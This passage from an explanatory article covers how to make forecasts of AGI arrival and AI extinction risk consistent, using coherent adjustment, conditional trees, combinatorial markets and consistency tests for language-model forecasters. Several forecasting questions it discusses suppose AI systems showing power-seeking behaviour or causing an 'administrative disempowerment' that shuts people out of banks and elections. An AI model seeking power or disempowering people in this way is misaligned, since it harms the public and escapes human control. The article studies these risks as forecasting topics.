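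The survey did not test for the opposite error, a total risk that is too high for the conditional risk. This error matters for AGI because most forecasters think AGI is very likely to arrive this century. If someone gives AGI a 96% chance of arriving, and extinction a 1% chance if it does, their total risk of extinction can be at most about 5%, even if they think extinction is certain without AGI.

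In a later round, seven of the superforecasters gave a probability for each of the sixteen combinations of four nearer events happening or not happening, and a risk given each combination. The sixteen probabilities had to sum to 100%, and the researchers showed each person the total risk their answers implied. This calculation uses the law of total probability, with scenarios in place of arrival periods. Two of the seven changed their totals, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. At least seven months had passed since the earlier survey, so they may have been responding to news about AI rather than to the exercise.

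The group's average also rose, from 0.25% to 0.94%, but the two revisions can explain a rise to only about 0.8%. The rest probably comes from the pooling, because McCaslin and colleagues averaged the scenario probabilities and the risks separately before multiplying. This can inflate a total, as it did for Dana, Emil and Fay.

### Moving the numbers as little as possible

When people are no longer available to revise their answers, a program can do it for them. M-Phi's *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, traces the usual method to a 2006 paper by Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi. Their coherent approximation principle picks the coherent set of probabilities that lies closest to the numbers people gave. A common measure of closeness is the sum of the squared changes. For Gita, the program looks for a chance of AGI a, a conditional risk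 r and a total c that minimise

(a − 0.75)² + (r − 0.10)² + (c − 0.02)²

while keeping c at least as large as a × r.

| | Gita's entry | Nearest coherent set |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2041 | 75% | 74.7% |
| Extinction, given AGI by 2041 | 10% | 7.4% |
| Extinction overall | 2% | 5.5% |

The timeline hardly moves, because cutting the chance of AGI by one point lowers the product by only a tenth of a point, while cutting the conditional risk by one point lowers it by three quarters of a point. The total nearly triples, which Gita might reject if she had thought hardest about the 2%. The method spreads the correction across her forecasts without any information about which one is wrong.

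*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) applies the idea to groups. Plain averaging requires every expert to be coherent and answer every question, but real experts often do neither. The paper's method can measure distance using only the numbers each expert gave. This would suit Metaculus, where far more people forecast the timeline than the risk of catastrophe for each arrival date.

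The worst contradiction on Metaculus was in early 2025, when the forecasts were 7% for extinction within five years of AGI and about 2% for extinction by 2100. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving early enough for those five years to end by 2100, the smallest change that makes the two forecasts consistent moves them to 4.9% and 4.4%, counting both equally. Counting every forecaster equally, with 100 people behind the 7% and 1,700 behind the 2%, moves them to 2.5% and 2.3%. By October 2025 the members themselves had lowered the 7% to 2%. But weighting by number of forecasters favours the more popular question, and the people who answered the less popular one may have thought about it more.

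Predd and colleagues found that such repairs made group forecasts of sports and economic events more accurate, and other researchers have since extended the method to US presidential elections. All of these events resolve soon enough for researchers to score the forecasts, so the gain may not carry over to forecasts about 2100.

Later versions also give some forecasters more weight. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* accounts for differences in how trustworthy forecasters are, while *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* weights each person by how coherent their own answers are. Weighting by coherence could give more weight to the wrong people on extinction questions, because a Metaculus member who enters 1% for every kind of extinction, with or without AGI, is perfectly coherent but may not have thought about the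 questions.

Whoever repairs the forecasts must also decide whether to repair each person's answers before or after pooling them. The order matters unless the repair method suits the pooling rule. In the flu example from Pettigrew, repairing by the smallest squared change turns Amira's 50% and 10% into 70% and 30%, and Benito's 20% and 60% into 30% and 70%. With 40% of the weight on Amira, the average chance of a pandemic is 46%, and averaging before repairing gives the same result. But if the repair instead scales each pair to add to 100%, repairing first gives 48% and averaging first gives 44%.

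### Conditional trees

Forecasts that fit together can still be useless if nobody learns anything from the conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its study mainly to find better conditions. A conditional tree links nearer events to a distant outcome, and each branch shows the forecaster's estimate of the risk if that event happened. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and then named events, at least 10% likely, that would change it most. The best questions won a $1,000 prize. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, screened them with ratings that took a minute each, and had eight superforecasters spend about 20 minutes on each remaining question.

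McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind. Let U be extinction from AI by 2100 and c the nearer event. Then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability has moved from another:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

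The result is how much the forecaster expects her logarithmic score on U to improve from learning whether c happens. Dividing it by the improvement she would expect from learning the answer to U gives a percentage of the maximum expected improvement.

For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that, before 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or other basic services. This person said such an event would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For the overall risk to stay at 0.1%, the risk if the event doesn't happen must be about 0.05%.

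| | Probability | Risk of extinction | D | Probability × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 0.5% | 10% | 0.367 | 0.00183 |
| It doesn't happen | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Value of information | | | | 0.00198 |

Learning U itself would be worth 0.0079, so the question provides 25% of the maximum value. Nearly all of that value comes from an outcome that the forecaster thinks has one chance in 200.

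On average, the study's questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Both comparisons used answers from only seven or eight people. One person gave a rating of 25% on a question that the other seven rated at about 0.5% on average, and without that answer the ratio of nine falls to roughly six. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the researchers screened their own questions mostly for informativeness but chose the platform questions for their popularity.

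A popular Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040 scored only 0.14% with the superforecasters. They gave it a 53% chance, but on average a positive answer would not have changed their estimate of extinction risk. The concerned experts, whose average estimate was 16.8%, would have raised theirs by a factor of 1.4. The sceptics would therefore learn almost nothing about extinction from the arrival of AGI. The Metaculus community would also learn little, because it already expects AGI. With a 96% chance of AGI this century and a 1% chance of extinction, learning whether AGI arrives captures only about 0.7% of the maximum, even if extinction can come only through AGI. Forecasters can learn more from conditions on the date AGI arrives, or on what AI systems do once they exist.

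The study's questions attracted few forecasters when the Institute posted them on the platforms. The researchers had suspected that complicated, technical questions would be less fun to forecast. In October 2024, Metaculus' question on whether an AI system would be shut down before 2050 for showing power-seeking behaviour had 12 forecasters and a median of 70%, compared with 38% in the study. In January 2025, its question on whether AI would cause an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 had 16 forecasters and a median of 7.9%, compared with an average of 16% among the study's superforecasters. By October 2025, the question on whether governments would respond inadequately to an AI disaster had 34 forecasters, who put the chance at 80%.

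Two Manifold markets test whether good conditions are enough to make forecasts agree. In December 2025, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 34% with five traders. The conditional prices from May 2026, 34% if it happens and 8% if it doesn't, imply about a 17% risk of a collapse to 5,000 people. In May 2025, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behaviour?* stood at 66% with eight traders, and its conditional prices of 45% and 13% imply a 34% risk. The two estimates should match, but one is twice the other. The prices come from different months, but markets this thin rarely move without a trade, so it is more likely that a handful of people priced each part separately.

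### One market for every combination

The economist Robin Hanson designed a combinatorial market, in which such clashes cannot arise. Ordinary platforms run a separate market for each question, but a combinatorial market has one automated market maker that keeps a price for every combination of outcomes and adds these prices to get all the others. With one yes-or-no question about AGI and one about extinction, there are four combinations.

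Suppose a market puts the risk of extinction given AGI by 2040 at 12%, and a trader thinks it should be 20%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes Hanson's logarithmic design, in which a trader who moves the price of the outcome that happens from p₀ to p′ earns w × ln(p′ / p₀), where w is the size of the operator's subsidy. Let w be 100 mana.

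| What happens | Price before | Price after | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2040, extinction by 2100 | 9% | 15% | +51 |
| AGI by 2040, no extinction | 66% | 60% | −10 |
| No AGI by 2040, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| No AGI by 2040, no extinction | 24% | 24% | 0 |

Her trade simultaneously raises the conditional risk from 12% to 20% and the overall risk from 10% to 16%. The price of AGI by 2040 stays at 75% because she has expressed no view about it. She gains and loses nothing if AGI doesn't arrive, so nobody has to cancel the market and take back profits. Even with this design, she couldn't collect her 51 mana after an extinction.

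The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no question, so thirty questions produce more than a billion. With that many, an operator has to restrict the combinations or approximate the prices. Finding the nearest coherent set has the same problem, and *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, addresses how to make that calculation manageable. The subsidy grows much more slowly. If all combinations start at the same price, the operator can lose at most w times the natural logarithm of their number. With w at 100 mana, that is 139 mana for two questions and about 2,080 for thirty.

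Thin trading is harder to solve. The market maker quotes a price for every combination, including those nobody has considered, and the prices are consistent even if one person set them all. A careless trade on an obscure conditional would also change every linked price. On Manifold, 814 traders had bet in the market on extinction by AI before 2100, while the market on the study's four conditions had two traders. Linking them would let either of those two move a price that hundreds of people had set. The other traders could correct the price and profit, but only if they noticed the mistake and were willing to tie up mana for decades. A larger subsidy would make every price harder to move but cost the operator more.

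### Consistency tests for AI forecasters

Few people will answer hundreds of linked questions, but a language model can do so in minutes. Researchers can then test its answers for contradictions long before the events occur. Paleka and colleagues wrote ten such tests. One checks that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 100%, another checks that P(A) × P(B|A) equals P(A and B), and a third applies the law of total probability.

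They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, if the forecasts were prices in Hanson's market with a one-dollar subsidy. A forecaster who gives one party a 50% chance of winning an election and the other party 60% loses about one cent, and they counted any larger loss as a failure. The same measure can be applied to the forecasts on Metaculus. In early 2025 the five-year question implied at least a 6.3% chance of extinction by 2100, while the direct forecast was between 1% and 2%. A trader could have guaranteed a profit of between 1.3 and 2.4 cents, so the pair fails. In the autumn of 2025 the implied minimum was 1.9% and the direct forecast was 1%. The guaranteed profit was 0.15 cents, so the pair passes.

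The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers tested forecasters built on models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, on 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

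| Test | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B\|A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten tests together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

How well forecasters handled conditional probabilities predicted their accuracy better than their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for AI models. MMLU error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. Some of the link between handling conditional probabilities and accuracy exists because stronger models do better at both, and the sample of forecasters was small. Following the law of total probability, the rule behind the implied total risk, predicted accuracy poorly on this measure. One reason may be that a forecaster can follow it without knowing anything, for example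 by answering 50% to every question.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, worked out the most profitable bets against its answers, and used the resulting coherent probabilities as the new forecast. Consistency improved on the tests the program used, but neither consistency on other tests nor accuracy improved reliably. The gains that Predd and colleagues found probably depended on combining forecasts from many people who know different things, whereas here a single model supplied all the answers.

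Splitting a question into parts has worked better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write questions about events in late 2025 and resolve them afterwards. On a subset of these questions, forecasts that drew on answers to subquestions had a Brier score of 0.132, compared with 0.141 without them. This is a modest improvement, on events only a few months away. The researchers did not test whether the answers were consistent, so the improvement may come from the extra research that subquestions prompt.

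Coherent forecasts can still disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, sceptical superforecasters and concerned experts went through the same check, and their average estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were 0.25% and 16.8%. At least one of these averages must be badly wrong, but the rules of probability can't show which. Better questions may not settle the disagreement soon either. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks looking for events, most of them due by 2030, that would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by about 1.2 points.
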